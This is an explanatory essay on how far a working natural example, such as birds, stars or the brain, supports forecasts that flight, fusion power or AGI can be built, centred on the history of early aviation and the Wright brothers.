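# Birds, stars and brains: how far a natural example predicts that a technology can be built

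## Background: arguing from a working natural example to a working machine

A natural existence proof is a working example in nature that people take as evidence that something can work. Inventors have argued from such examples for centuries, and people who forecast technology still do. The simplest version of the argument is that if nature does something, people can build a machine that does it too. By this reasoning, people can build a flying machine because birds fly, a fusion power station because stars run on nuclear fusion, and a machine that thinks as well as a person because the human brain thinks.

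In notebooks from roughly 1488 to 1505, Leonardo da Vinci described the bird as an instrument that works by mathematical law, and held that it was "within the capacity of man to reproduce with all its movements". In the version of the passage in Discovering da Vinci's *The Flying Machine*, he then said that the copy would be weaker than a bird and worse at keeping its balance, so the pilot would have to make up the difference. He took the plan seriously enough to specify a test over a lake, with a long wineskin round the pilot's waist as a float.

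The same argument appears in other fields where engineers have not yet matched nature. Foresight Institute's *Part I*, an account of the engineer Eric Drexler's proposals for manufacturing with molecular machines, cites the machinery of living cells as an "existence proof" that such systems are possible. The Council on Foreign Relations advertised a June evening on fusion in its *Science Fair Series* (2026) by asking whether the energy that powers the stars could also power a home.

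### Possible, achievable, dated

"People can build X" can mean three different things, and people who argue from nature tend to slip from one to the next. The weakest claim is that X is possible in principle, meaning that the laws of physics allow it whether or not people can build it. A stronger claim is that X is achievable with human tools, materials, money and knowledge. The strongest is the dated claim that somebody will have built X by a given year.

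A tomato seed shows the gap between what physics allows and what people can build. It weighs a few milligrams, yet in wet soil it grows into a plant as tall as a person that runs on sunlight, repairs much of its own damage and produces hundreds more seeds. Physics therefore allows a device of that size to do all this. But no laboratory can assemble a working tomato seed from bottled chemicals, because nobody has tools that could put all the parts in place and nobody knows what every part does. Even if laboratories manage it one day, the seed gives no evidence about whether that will happen in 2040 or 2240.

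A natural example proves that physics allows X, as long as X describes what nature really does. It is much weaker evidence about when people will build a machine that does X. Birds flew just as well in 1400 as in 1900, so their flight cannot explain why the airplane arrived when it did, and nobody in 1400 could have used it to predict how long the wait would be. A natural example is evidence about what Drexler calls the "timeless implications of known physical law", which he separates from the "time-bound consequences of human actions" in a passage reprinted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*.

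A machine can also work by 2040 only if people can build it, and they can build it only if physics allows it, so the probability falls or stays the same at each step from possible to achievable to achieved by a given date. This limits how far a natural example can move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a machine a 20 per cent chance of working by 2040 and a 5 per cent chance of being physically impossible. A natural example that only removes that doubt raises the forecast to about 21 per cent (0.20 divided by 0.95). Someone who thought the machine only 40 per cent likely to be possible, and 8 per cent likely to work by 2040, should move from 8 per cent to 20. How far the same example should move a forecast therefore depends on how much the forecaster doubted that the machine was possible.

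### Three cases: flight, fusion and artificial general intelligence

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, releasing energy because the products weigh slightly less than the original nuclei. The engineering goal is a power station that produces more energy this way than it consumes and sells the surplus as electricity. *Fusion's 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes the difficulty of keeping the fuel hot enough for nuclei to fuse while heat continually escapes. The Sun manages this through its enormous mass, which no reactor can reproduce.

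When the astronomer Arthur Eddington first used the stars as a natural example, nobody knew that they ran on fusion. telescoper.blog's *Eddington in Cardiff 100 years ago today* (2020) credits him as the first to propose this, in an address on 24 August 1920. The standard theory then was that stars shine because they slowly shrink. Eddington (1920), in *The Internal Constitution of the Stars*, objected that this made the Sun only about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the geological evidence. It also implied that the period of the pulsing star Delta Cephei should shorten by 40 seconds every year, but observers had found a change of a tenth of a second at most. The star had to be drawing on some other store of energy. Eddington found a candidate in new measurements by the chemist Francis Aston, which showed that a helium atom weighs about 1 part in 120 less than the four hydrogen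 atoms that could form it. If hydrogen initially made up even 5 per cent of a star's mass, turning it into helium would release enough heat.

Eddington reasoned in both directions between nature and the laboratory. Ernest Rutherford had been breaking up atoms at Cambridge, and Eddington remarked that what physicists could do there "may not be too difficult in the sun". He also said that if the stars do run on subatomic energy, that brings the dream of controlling it "a little nearer to fulfilment". He took some encouragement from the stars but didn't predict when the dream would be achieved.

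It took 102 years for a controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than the energy that drove it. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, date this to 5 December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, produced 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the laser energy it put in. In April 2025 the ratio reached 4.13. That ratio counts the laser light but not the electricity needed to run the lasers, so the result is still some way from a power station. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, counted the facility in August 2026 as the only machine past break-even. Shankland works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which hopes that its own machine, SPARC, still under construction in late November, will be next.

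The company's account of SPARC shows the gap between possible and achievable. Its chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, recalled that outside experts who reviewed the early design agreed that the plasma physics would work but worried that nobody would be able to build the magnets. The company is telling its own success story, and its account should be read with that in mind, but the existence of stars could not have shown whether people could build those magnets. A large prototype magnet that worked in 2021 did much to settle that doubt.

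People who accept that fusion works in stars still disagree widely about when it will supply electricity on Earth. Bob Mumgaard, who runs Commonwealth Fusion Systems, told a G20 meeting that fusion could be on the US grid in the early 2030s, according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). A rival company, Helion, has said that it plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) is sceptical of that promise, and Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported in September that Helion was quietly hedging on the timing. There is reason to be wary of these dates, both because the firms raise money on their schedules and because the Sun's example is not evidence for one date over another.

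Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task", but note that researchers have not agreed on what exactly would qualify. Since the first computers, people have pointed to the brain to argue that machines could think. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, the mathematician Alan Turing gave one reason to believe that thinking machines were possible: engineers could already imitate small parts of a person, such as the ear with a microphone and the eye with a television camera.

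A more recent example shows how quickly the three claims can merge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023) calls the brain an "existence proof" that a blind process of trial and selection can produce general intelligence. A few lines away, it forecasts that machines able to emulate people on most tasks are plausible within the decade and probable within 15 years. The essay concedes that a network able to imitate the brain might exist in theory and still be impractical to train. To connect the brain example to the forecast, it borrows a model that combines the measured returns from training larger AI systems with trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The model's median date is 2036. That date comes from the trends, so the existence of brains gives a reader who doubts the trends no reason to accept it.

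Forecasts of AGI involve very large amounts of computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip running steadily at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 79 years to do that much computation, and a thousand such chips would need about a month. Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousand chips is three orders of magnitude more than one.

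| Natural example | Engineering goal | Early use as an argument | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | A flying machine that carries a person | Leonardo's notebooks, about 1488–1505 | Achieved: the Wright brothers flew a powered airplane in December 1903 |
| The Sun and other stars | A power station that runs on fusion | Eddington, August 1920 | Partly achieved: one laser facility has passed break-even, and no fusion power station exists |
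| The human brain | AGI | Turing, 1948 | Disputed: AI systems do much expert intellectual work, and researchers share no agreed test for AGI |

The dates in the third column are for early uses, which may not be the earliest. About four centuries passed between Leonardo's notes and the first airplane, and a century between Eddington's address and a single break-even fusion experiment. Both men were right about what nature showed, but neither could have predicted from it how long the technology would take.

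### Why forecasters turn to nature

Forecasters have plenty of evidence about a technology that already partly works, such as prices, test results and trend lines. Before the first prototype, they have almost none of this. They must rely on calculations from known physics, expert opinion, the history of other inventions, and sometimes a working example in nature.

Epoch AI point out in their guide to a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a transformative technology is especially hard to predict when few earlier technologies resemble it. Cotra responded to this difficulty by treating the brain as a "proof of concept" and using it to estimate how much computation an equivalent machine would need. Forecasters call such estimates biological anchors. They use a natural example as a source of measurements, as well as evidence that something is possible. A bird has a weight, a wing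 area and a muscle power, and a brain has a size and a rate of activity. Until somebody builds a machine, those may be the only measurements anyone has of a thing that does the job, though they may not be the right ones.

The lack of a natural example, however, is only weak evidence that a technology can't be built. No animal can fly to orbit, so a forecaster who waited for a natural example would have missed spaceflight. Drexler modeled his reasoning about future machines on that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer who worked out from physics alone that rockets could leave the Earth.

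Natural examples can also make a technology seem harder to build. Some people conclude that a machine to match the brain must be a long way off because brains are intricate, poorly understood and very energy-efficient. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* rejects that inference, citing the airplane as a precedent. It argues that evolution tends to make things complicated and efficient, even where a simple and wasteful design would serve human purposes nearly as well or better. On this view, the brain would look exactly as it does now even if powerful AI required only a simple artificial network ten times the brain's size.

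## Saying exactly what the natural example proves: birds as evidence for and against the flying machine

In the 1880s two contributors to the American magazine Popular Science Monthly drew opposite conclusions from birds about whether a flying machine could be built. In *Flying-Machines*, published in November 1885, Mather reviewed a long run of failures, from medieval tower-jumpers to steam-driven models, and admitted that the results were "far from encouraging". But he wrote that birds "completely refute the arguments of those who say" that a successful flying machine is impossible. The geologist Joseph Le Conte used birds to argue that it was impossible in "The Problem of a Flying-Machine", published in the November 1888 issue (*Volume 34*).

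Le Conte's case had three premises. The first was that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds (23 kg) can fly, and that flying animals had reached this limit but failed to pass it. The second was that an animal's body is a far more effective machine than any that engineers can hope to make, so a flying machine can't weigh much more than 50 pounds either. The third was that a flying machine with its fuel and operator must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds (136 to 181 kg). He concluded that a machine able to raise, support and propel itself was physically impossible.

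Le Conte's conclusion follows if his premises are true, and he at least said how big his birds and his machine were. Mather was vaguer. By a flying machine he meant something heavier than air that lifts itself by its own power, drives itself forward, copes with gusts and stays up for a long while in tolerable safety. Birds do all that, but the largest bird in his table of wing areas is a crane, and the machine in his calculations weighed 600 pounds. A crane proves that something heavier than air can fly, but it doesn't answer Le Conte's objection that 600 pounds is too heavy.

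Before Le Conte, people had already used the range of sizes among flying animals to argue that a larger machine could fly. Ptak (2021) reprints parts of an 1848 *Scientific American* article whose author reasoned from the mosquito up to the condor and then to a still larger machine, and expected people to fly one day, though not soon. Le Conte looked at the same series of animals and took the size of the largest as an upper limit.

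### Whether nature had reached a limit

Le Conte's figure is about right for living birds. The heaviest that can fly are bustards, the largest of which weigh around 20 kg, a little under 50 pounds. But living birds are a small sample of all the animals that have ever flown.

In 1971 a student, Douglas Lawson, found the wing bones of a pterosaur in Texas. Pterosaurs were flying reptiles that died out with the dinosaurs, and Lawson's, *Quetzalcoatlus*, had a wingspan of about 10 metres. Estimates of its weight vary a lot, and older ones go as low as 70 kg. Many palaeontologists now favour 200 to 250 kg, and one estimate of more than 500 kg came with the suggestion that the animal couldn't fly. Even 70 kg is three times Le Conte's limit, and 200 kg is more than he allowed for the lightest possible flying machine with a man on board.

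Pterosaurs were also built differently from birds. Their wings were sheets of skin, and many researchers think they took off by vaulting from all four limbs. This let their powerful flight muscles help with the launch, whereas a bird has to jump or run with its legs. If these researchers are right, 50 pounds is roughly the limit for a feathered animal that takes off from its hind legs, and Le Conte mistook it for the limit for all animals.

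He also wrongly assumed that nature had been trying to make heavier flyers. A very large bird needs more food and usually breeds more slowly, and either could keep birds well below the weight at which physics would stop them flying. The absence of 100-kg birds is therefore weaker evidence against a heavy flying machine than a determined engineer's failure to build one would be.

### Whether muscle beats any engine

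Mather had rejected the second premise before Le Conte wrote it down. He said that muscles are strong but steel is stronger, and that although a bird has great power for its weight, "we can exceed it". Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* gives some evidence for this. It describes a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced just over one horsepower. The magazine pointed out that a wild goose often weighs more than that and must fly on vastly less power.

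But according to the same article, the seventeenth-century anatomist Giovanni Borelli put the power of a flying goose at 400 horsepower. Anyone who believed that figure would have had to give up on flying machines. The goose showed that flight was possible, but nobody could use it to judge whether an engine was powerful enough until someone had a sensible estimate of how much power a goose uses.

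Part of the confusion comes from the word "effective", which can refer to fuel economy or to power for weight. Le Conte had a point about fuel economy, because muscle turned more of its fuel into useful work than the small steam engines of the 1880s did. But fuel economy mainly determines how far a flyer can go. To get off the ground, a flyer needs enough power for its weight, and a light engine can provide more power for its weight than muscle even if it wastes fuel.

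The magazine printed a reply to Le Conte in its correspondence pages in February 1889, but a set of measurements changed the argument more. Around 1890 the physicist Samuel Langley mounted flat plates on a long whirling arm and measured how much weight they could carry through the air. He concluded that existing engines could hold heavy bodies up at high speed, though he had not worked out how to steer them. By his figures, one horsepower could support as much as 200 pounds. He also found that the faster a plate moved, the less power it needed to stay up.

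Langley was too optimistic on both counts. The power that a bird or an airplane needs generally follows a U-shaped curve, falling as speed increases until air resistance makes it rise again. His best figure implies that the Wright brothers' 750-pound airplane could have flown on less than 4 horsepower, but its engine produced about 12. Still, he had tested a way of flying without flapping, which Le Conte's argument did not cover.

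Le Conte reconsidered the question in 1894 in light of Langley's experiments, though he still saw serious difficulties. Nobody could yet balance a powered machine in gusty air, steer it reliably, start it in all conditions or land it safely wherever it came down. These problems were reasons to expect a long wait, but they did not prove that the machine could never work.

Langley himself warned the inventor Hiram Maxim that some unknown effect of scale might keep a large machine from flying even if small plates performed well. Maxim replied that size could also help, because the operator makes up a smaller share of a big machine's weight and a large engine can weigh less per horsepower than a tiny one. Maxim still thought it unwise to build too large a machine.

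### What happens when a bird gets bigger

Langley's worry has a real basis. If a flyer of length L is enlarged without changing its shape, its wing area grows as L² and its weight as L³, so each square metre of wing has to carry more weight. A bird twice as long has four times the wing area and eight times the weight.

At a given wing angle, the lift from a wing is proportional to its area times the square of its speed. To stay up, the flyer needs lift equal to its weight:

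L² × speed² ∝ L³, so speed ∝ L^(1/2)

The power needed is the drag multiplied by the speed. For flyers of one shape, drag is roughly a fixed fraction of weight, which means that the power needed per kilogram rises in step with speed. Since length grows as the cube root of weight:

power per kilogram ∝ L^(1/2) ∝ weight^(1/6)

Watkins calculates that a bird twice as long as another must move about 41 per cent faster to take off, and that a wild duck, perhaps six times as long as a songbird, must move about two and a half times as fast.

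Real birds follow the rule surprisingly well. An Australian crane weighs something like 200 to 300 times as much as a sparrow, so if the two had exactly the same shape, the sparrow should have about six or seven times as much wing per pound. Mather's table, which he took from a French investigator, M. de Lucy, gives the sparrow 2.7 square feet of wing per pound and the crane 0.41, a ratio of 6.6.

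A 10-kg bird enlarged to 340 kg, about the weight of the Wrights' first airplane with its pilot, would be 34 times heavier. The sixth root of 34 is 1.8, so it would need 1.8 times as much power per kilogram. That is a handicap, but hardly an impossible one. A 400-tonne airliner is 40,000 times heavier than the original bird, and by the same rule it needs only about six times the power per kilogram.

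Muscle power limits how large a flying bird can be. A kilogram of flight muscle does roughly the same work in each contraction whether the bird is large or small, so its power depends on how often it contracts. Large wings beat more slowly than small ones, so each kilogram of muscle supplies less power in a larger bird. But heavier birds need more power per kilogram of body weight, and at some weight they can no longer take off. The limit Le Conte noticed was real, but it came from the way birds produce power, and an engine turning a propeller doesn't have to slow down to the beat of a wing.

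### The machine was not an enlarged bird

Le Conte's argument also tacitly assumes that a flying machine would have a bird's proportions. We can check this by comparing wing loading, the weight that each square metre of wing carries. The second row of the table below is an imaginary albatross enlarged by the rule above.

| Flyer | Weight (kg) | Wing area (m²) | Wing loading (kg/m²) | Airspeed (mph) |
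|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wandering albatross | 10 | 0.65 | 15 | about 35 |
| The same bird enlarged 34 times by weight | 340 | 7 | 50 | about 63 |
| Wright Flyer with pilot, 1903 | 340 | 47 | 7 | 31 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* with pilot, 1979 | 98 | 45 | 2 | about 12 |

The Wrights gave their Flyer about seven times as much wing area as an albatross enlarged to the same weight would have. Each square metre of wing carried half the load it carries on a living albatross, and the Flyer flew a little more slowly than the bird despite weighing 34 times as much. It had 0.68 square feet of wing per pound, which puts it between the vulture and the crane in Mather's figures.

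The Wrights could do this because they made their wings from cloth stretched over light wooden frames, set one above the other and braced with wires. A bird can't grow a second pair of wings braced to the first. The struts and wires added drag, so the Flyer needed more power than the scaling rule alone would suggest, roughly 20 watts of useful power per kilogram against about 7 for a gliding albatross. It flew because its engine could supply that power. If Le Conte had been right that no engine could compete with muscle, the big wings would not have been enough.

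The last row of the table separates the effect of shape from the effect of the engine. The *Gossamer Albatross* had no engine, and in June 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled it across the English Channel with legs that evolved for walking and running. With Allen on board it weighed about 215 pounds, more than four times Le Conte's natural limit and well below what he thought a machine must weigh. It could fly on so little power because it had an enormous wing for its weight and moved no faster than a bicycle. It was fragile and nearly useless in a strong wind, but it shows that muscle can lift far more than 50 pounds if the rest of the machine isn't shaped like a bird.

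Mather had already dropped the bird's proportions, apparently without drawing any conclusion from it. He gave his imaginary 600-pound machine the same wing area per pound as the crane, which comes to 246 square feet. A crane enlarged to 600 pounds with the same proportions would have only about a third of that. He also thought copying a wing's motion was as unpromising as building a steam road-wagon that imitated a horse.

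### Size, speed and duty

Mather mistakenly insisted that the machine must first lift itself from the ground by driving air downwards. He calculated that supporting 2.4 pounds per square foot of wing would mean pushing the air down at about 22 miles per hour, which would take at least 18 horsepower.

He then imagined the same machine facing a 23-mile-an-hour breeze with its wings tilted by 5 degrees. The wind would carry 278 of the 600 pounds, and he put the total power at only 7½ horsepower. That is too low because he allowed half a horsepower for holding the machine against 56 pounds of drag, which takes at least 3.4 at that airspeed (56 pounds times 34 feet per second, divided by 550). The corrected total is about 10½ horsepower, still far less than 18.

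A machine can get the same help in still air by running along the ground, because lift depends on speed through the air, whether that speed comes from wind or from running. Heavy birds take off this way, and Watkins remarks that an aviary for large birds needs no roof if it is too short for them to run in. Yet Mather mocked other inventors' proposals for a running start. One design had to roll down a hill, and another ran on wheels, which he pictured bumping over stones and fences on landing.

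In his telegram of 17 December 1903, which opens *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of NASA history, Orville Wright reported four flights against a 21-mile wind, "started from level with engine power alone". The machine met Le Conte's demand that it raise itself, though it did so with a running start along a rail into a headwind. Popular Science Monthly, which had published both sides of the dispute, reported the Wrights' success in March 1904 in a survey by the engineer Octave Chanute.

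Mather and Le Conte would both have argued better if they had first written down the size, speed and duty that birds demonstrate. Duty means how the flyer starts, what it carries, how long it keeps going and in what conditions. For example, a large albatross weighs about 10 kg and flies at about 35 miles per hour. After a running start, it can stay aloft for hours over a windy ocean, carrying no load except food. The machine that people wanted in 1888 had to weigh hundreds of pounds, carry a person, and fly over land in whatever weather there was.

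The albatross settles the question only where those two descriptions overlap. It shows that something heavier than air can stay up for hours under its own control, but not that a machine 34 times heavier can. To show that, a forecaster needs calculations like the ones above or experiments like Langley's. Somebody in 1888 who doubted flying machines only because of their weight had no reason to change their mind after watching an albatross. Similarly, Le Conte's 50-pound limit on birds was a reason to doubt muscle-powered, flapping, bird-shaped machines of 300 pounds, but very little reason to doubt any other kind.

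### Natural examples that people misread

Soaring birds posed another problem, because it wasn't clear how they stayed up. An albatross can circle for hours with its wings held still, and Charles Darwin had watched condors do much the same. This baffled Mather, who complained that all would be well if the albatross "would only occasionally deign to flap a wing". He reasoned that a kite stays up because a string holds it against the wind, but a bird has no string, so a steady wind should carry it along.

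Others reasoned that if an albatross can cross an ocean without flapping, an airplane should not need an engine. In the 1894 pamphlet *The Problem of Manflight*, Means reported the view of a writer named Wellington that the power of the wind makes a motor unnecessary.

Mather was right that a perfectly steady, level wind can't keep anything up. Condors stay up by circling in rising air. An albatross gains energy by climbing and diving between the slower wind near the waves and the faster wind above. Sailplanes have since travelled hundreds of miles on rising air, so Wellington was right that flight without a motor is possible, but it works only where the air is moving in the right way. An aircraft carrying a passenger between towns on a calm evening needs an engine, and soaring birds gave no evidence that it could do without one.

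An older argument had the same form as the argument from birds, but its natural example didn't exist. Many alchemists believed that metals ripen underground, with lead slowly turning into silver and gold, and they described their own work as speeding up this natural process. Ben Jonson made fun of the idea in his 1610 comedy *The Alchemist*, where a swindler assures a customer that lead and other metals "would be gold, if they had time". The alchemists' logic was fine, but lead in a mine doesn't turn into gold, however long it stays there. Miners often found different metals in the same rock, and the alchemists took them for stages of one process.

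Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have since turned lead into gold, in amounts far too small to see. The alchemists were right that one metal can become another, but the ore in the mines was not evidence for it.

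## Deciding what to copy and what must improve: birds and the first airplanes

Unlike ripening lead, birds really do what people wanted a machine to do. But a bird has curved wings, feathers, hollow bones, a flapping stroke and quick reflexes, and an inventor watching it fly can't see which of these a machine needs. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, studied birds closely. So did Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio. All three copied some features and ignored others, and the Wrights had to look elsewhere for an engine and a propeller.

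Forecasters must similarly decide which quantity has to improve before a machine will work, so that they can track it. For flight, the usual candidate is the engine's power-to-weight ratio. If that was what held inventors back, someone in 1880 could have tracked this ratio and made a decent guess at the date of the first airplane. The guess would have been much less reliable if inventors also faced several other obstacles.

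### Soaring birds and the case for practising first

In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1900) told the engineer that buzzards (vultures) were proof of "the value of skill, and the partial needlessness of motors". A bird that stays up for hours without flapping uses very little of its own power. Wright concluded that a person could learn to fly before anyone built a suitable engine.

In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wright brothers describe two camps in the 1890s. Samuel Langley and Hiram Maxim worked mainly on powered machines, while Lilienthal and Chanute worked on gliding. The brothers sided with Lilienthal and Chanute, partly because they disliked seeing costly machinery mounted on wings that nobody knew how to manage. They also thought Lilienthal had practised far too little. They estimated that he had spent about five hours in the air over five years, a few seconds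 at a time.

A glider also gave them a way to measure how much power a flying machine would need. In still air, their 1901 glider sank at nearly 6 feet per second, and with its pilot it weighed 240 pounds. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, so gravity was doing the work of a small motor:

240 pounds × 6 feet per second ÷ 550 ≈ 2.6 horsepower

In a lecture to engineers that September, Wilbur gave his own figure of about 2⅓ horsepower. A motor would add weight and so require more power, and he estimated that a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough. The brothers therefore had a target for their engine more than a year before they started building it.

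The Wright brothers had planned to practice for hours at a time by hovering in a steady wind in a glider tethered by a rope, but their 1900 glider lifted so poorly that they got only about two minutes of gliding that year. In September and October 1902, they made nearly 1,000 glides.

What the brothers took from soaring birds was an order of work, with balance first and the engine last.

### The curve of a wing

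A bird's wing arches from front to back. Lilienthal measured the force of the air on flat and curved surfaces, found that the curved ones did much better, and published the results in 1889 in a book on bird flight. Other investigators doubted his figures and the advantage of curved surfaces, so the Wrights checked both.

They flew their 1901 glider empty, like a kite, and measured how hard the wind pulled it backwards. Air pushes on a flat plate at right angles to its surface, which means that the tilt of the plate fixes the ratio of backward pull to lift. At 13 degrees, a flat wing lifting the glider's 108 pounds would feel a backward pull of

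108 × sin 13° ÷ cos 13° ≈ 25 pounds

The scales showed only 23 pounds, and that included the resistance of all the struts and wires. The force on the curved wing had to be leaning forward, as Lilienthal had said.

Lilienthal's numbers were less useful to the Wright brothers than his principle. Their second glider had nearly twice the wing area of their first and used Lilienthal's wing curve, with a depth one twelfth of the wing's width from front to back. It produced barely a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur first thought that their wind gauge read almost 15 per cent too high, that the standard figure for wind pressure was at least 20 per cent too large, and that Lilienthal's value for small angles was nearly 50 per cent too large. Because lift depends on the square of the wind speed, these errors together would reduce it to about 42 per cent of the prediction (1 ÷ 1.15² ÷ 1.2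 ÷ 1.5). Interference between the upper and lower wings would bring it closer to a third. The brothers later blamed Lilienthal less and the standard figure more.

Birds had suggested a curved wing, but the Wrights had to find the right curve themselves. They then built two testing machines and tabulated the forces on nearly 50 small surfaces at every 2½ degrees from 0 to 45, about 900 readings in all. The wings of the 1903 Flyer had a curve of roughly one in twenty, much shallower than Lilienthal's.

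### From a buzzard's wing tips to wing warping

Lilienthal balanced his gliders by swinging his body towards whichever wing was rising. This works on a small glider in a light wind. But a pilot's weight and reach are fixed, while gusts push harder on larger wings and in stronger winds, so the method gets worse as machines get bigger.

Wilbur thought that birds used a more forceful method to regain their balance. In his May letter to Chanute, he wrote that a buzzard tipped partly over by a gust twists the rear edge of one wing tip up and the rear edge of the other down. The tip with its rear edge down meets the air at a steeper angle and gains lift, while the other tip loses lift, so the bird rolls about the line from its head to its tail until it is level again.

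To make a machine do this, Wilbur ignored the feathers and muscles and copied only the principle that the left and right wings should meet the air at different angles. The same wind that disturbs the machine also supplies the correcting force, which grows with wing area and wind speed just as the disturbance does.

Wilbur also needed wings that could twist without folding up. Chanute's biplane glider had two wings joined into a box by posts and diagonal wires, and Wilbur removed the wires that stopped the upper wing from sliding forwards or backwards. He suggested that Chanute take a square cardboard tube and treat two opposite sides as the wings. Pushing the upper side forward at one end and back at the other twists the whole tube, but it stays stiff from side to side. According to Orville's later account, Wilbur got this idea while twisting an empty inner-tube box in the bicycle shop, so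 this part of the invention owed more to the box than to birds.

Wright tried wing warping on models with about 15 square feet of wing, and then on the 165-square-foot glider of 1900. He told Chanute that November that a two-minute trial had been enough to prove the method. But the glider was flying as a kite at the time, and the controls were so awkward that nobody could work the warping and the front rudder together. In that year's free glides, two assistants ran alongside and pressed down whichever wing tip rose.

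Free flight in 1901 exposed a serious fault that the kite tests had not revealed. The wing with the steeper angle sank instead of rising, and the glider turned the wrong way. A steeper wing has more drag as well as more lift, and the drag slowed that side of the machine. If warping adds 10 per cent to a wing's lift but slows the wing by 5 per cent, the gain disappears (1.10 × 0.95² ≈ 0.99). A fixed fin at the back made the problem dangerously worse. The brothers fixed it with a movable upright rudder that worked together with the warping.

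They could hardly have copied this from a bird, because no bird has an upright tail fin. Wright (1900) had written in *Observations on Soaring*, a few pages of notes from about September, that birds seem to use the tail very little as a rudder.

The Wright brothers had not finished their work on balance when the Flyer left the ground in December 1903. In 1904 their new machine still sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and they did not fully solve this problem until the end of September 1905. Within about a week they were making flights of over 20 miles, circling a field.

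### How much the birds taught

Wilbur was a careful observer, but he was watching from the ground and sometimes changed his mind. In May 1900 he told Chanute that birds keep level partly by drawing in one wing. In September he wrote that they do not appear to draw in one wing more than the other.

In a more useful comparison, the same notes record that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, had more trouble balancing in strong winds than eagles and hawks, which hold theirs level. Most inventors of the time favoured a V because it tends to right a machine in calm air. The Wrights had given their 1900 glider a V too, but they disliked it in gusts and found control much easier once they straightened the wings. The birds and the glider were both evidence for level wings, though the glider alone would probably have been enough to settle the choice.

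Other people could watch the same birds. In 1910 Wilbur and Chanute fell out over whether the brothers had discovered warping. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute said that others had already proposed and tried it, but he gave the brothers "immense credit" for making it work. If he was right, people had known about the idea for some time without building an airplane that could turn safely.

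In his 1901 lecture, Wilbur said that a bird balances so expertly that a watcher doesn't notice the skill. "We only learn to appreciate it when we try to imitate it," he added. He compared learning to fly with learning to ride a difficult horse. Studying the horse from a fence is safer, he said, but most good riders learn by getting on.

Birds probably saved the Wrights some time, mainly by leading them to twist the wings instead of shifting the pilot's weight. Most of their effort went into things they could not have learned by watching birds, such as reliable figures for lift, the link between the rudder and the twisting of the wings, and a theory of propellers.

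### Why flapping had to go

Flapping is the most obvious feature of bird flight, but inventors who copied it mostly failed. A flapping wing provides both lift and thrust. Birds have little choice but to use their wings for both, because muscles can only pull and no bird has a joint that can spin all the way round.

A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, but an engineer can separate the two jobs. In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley engraved a small silver disc with a design that had a fixed wing for lift and separate paddles for thrust. This separation makes the machine much easier to develop. The Wrights could work on wings and balance for three years without an engine, but nobody can properly test the wing of a flapping machine until the engine works. Even Lilienthal, who made his name with fixed wings, meant to get thrust by flapping. He built two machines with moving wing tips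 and a small carbonic-acid motor, but never managed a powered flight.

The Wrights used propellers instead. They expected to borrow the theory from shipbuilders, but marine engineers had only rules of thumb, so the brothers spent months debating and working out their own. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling along a spiral, which let them use the tables they had made for wings. Their first pair turned 66 per cent of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. Twelve horsepower through these propellers did the work of 16 through the older kind, without adding any weight.

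Human-powered aircraft are a reasonable test of flapping, because a person supplies the power whether the aircraft has a propeller or flapping wings. The propeller-driven *Gossamer Albatross* flew for 2 hours and 49 minutes when it crossed the Channel in 1979. In August 2010, the University of Toronto's *Snowbird* became the first human-powered ornithopter, or flapping aircraft, to hold its height and speed. It had a wingspan of 32 metres, needed a tow from a car to take off, and then flew for 19.3 seconds.

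Copying the bird's stroke therefore took 31 years longer and gave a far worse result, even though *Snowbird*'s designers had better materials and computers. But far fewer people have worked on ornithopters, which must explain some of the delay. Flapping also suits small machines better, and toy ornithopters driven by rubber bands were flying in the 1870s. For a machine that has to carry a person, though, flapping looks like a poor choice.

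### Matching the power of a bird

Even if engineers were wrong to copy flapping, a bird's power might still have been a useful target. In *Flying*, a letter published in Scientific American in May 1853, "A Subscriber" wanted naturalists to measure how much power birds have for their weight, so that engineers could check any proposed flying ship against the figure before building it. The writer argued that a machine with a lower ratio than a bird "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air".

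This is false as a strict rule. The *Gossamer Albatross*, with its huge wing and low speed, flew on roughly 0.3 horsepower, or a little over 2 watts per kilogram, about a third of the power per kilogram that a real albatross needs to glide. Still, the subscriber's test was sensible for a machine with wings and speed like a bird's, and he had identified something that engineers could measure and improve. The editor added that they should also compare the fuel a machine needs with the food a bird needs, and this comparison turned out to matter a great deal.

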